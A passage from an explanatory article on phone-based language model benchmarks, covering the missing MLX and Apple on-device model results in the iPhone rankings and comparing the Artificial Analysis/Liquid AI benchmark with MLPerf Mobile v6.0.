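The published iPhone results don't include MLX yet. This is the easiest gap to fill, because Pipette's clients can already run MLX and the *Replication Guide* offers it as an alternative to llama.cpp. Artificial Analysis plans to add more software. Many iPhone app developers will have to choose between MLX and llama.cpp, so times for the same model in both would be useful. Until those are published, developers can run a few models in each, as long as the builds have about the same size and quality. The published quality scores don't necessarily apply to the MLX files, which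 come from a different conversion.

The most important omission is probably Apple's own language model, because it's already on the phone and apps can use it without asking the user to download several gigabytes. In June 2026, Apple announced a new generation of models developed with Google. Krause reports in *Apple Foundation Modelle* that the strongest of those that run on a phone require at least an iPhone 17 Pro. Owners of the phone in this benchmark can therefore use Apple's best on-device model, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of the 41 builds is better.

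Liquid AI says its Pipette app can measure the writing speed and end-to-end time of Apple's text model and run quality tests on it, but can't measure its prompt speed or peak memory. Liquid AI hasn't published any results and calls this future work. Even an incomplete entry would be useful, since developers mainly need to know whether a separate download is worth it. For now, the best approach is for developers to try Apple's model on their own app's requests first, and to look at the ranking only if the answers aren't good enough.

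### How MLPerf Mobile differs

MLPerf Mobile comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. Version 6.0, from June 2026, added tests of language models on Android phones to a suite that already covered tasks such as image generation and object detection.

It takes nearly the opposite approach to the August benchmark. Artificial Analysis and Liquid AI compare many models on a few phones, whereas MLPerf Mobile runs the same few models on many phones:

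| | Artificial Analysis and Liquid AI | MLPerf Mobile v6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 41 builds from many developers | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Quality tests | five tests, not run on the phone | questions from TinyMMLU and IFEval, run on the phone |
| Phones | those in Liquid AI's lab | Android phones with enough memory |
| Processor | graphics processor on iPhones, CPU on Android | CPU, or the neural processor for one model on one chip |
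| Who develops the software | Liquid AI | a consortium |

MLPerf Mobile is better suited to comparing phones, and no developer of a ranked model controls its software. It also measures accuracy on the phone, so it could reveal whether a phone gains speed by reducing output quality. That would be useful for testing neural processors, which often require a different kind of quantization.

It doesn't help much with choosing a model, because all three Llama models date from 2024 and it leaves out the much newer builds in the August benchmark. IFEval also has the overfitting problem described earlier.

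MLPerf Mobile doesn't completely avoid the problem of different processors either. Phones with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 can run Llama 3.1 8B on the neural processor, while other phones have to run it on the CPU. Differences between their results can therefore reflect software support as well as the chips. MLCommons plans to support the neural processors of more phones.

Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are in both MLPerf and Pipette's launch list, and both benchmarks can run them on an Android phone's CPU. Someone with a Galaxy S26 Ultra could run both apps and see whether the speeds roughly agree, after allowing for differences in quantization and request length. This would test Liquid AI's measurements with software that Liquid AI didn't write, but it wouldn't verify the iPhone times, because MLPerf's language tests don't run on iPhones yet.
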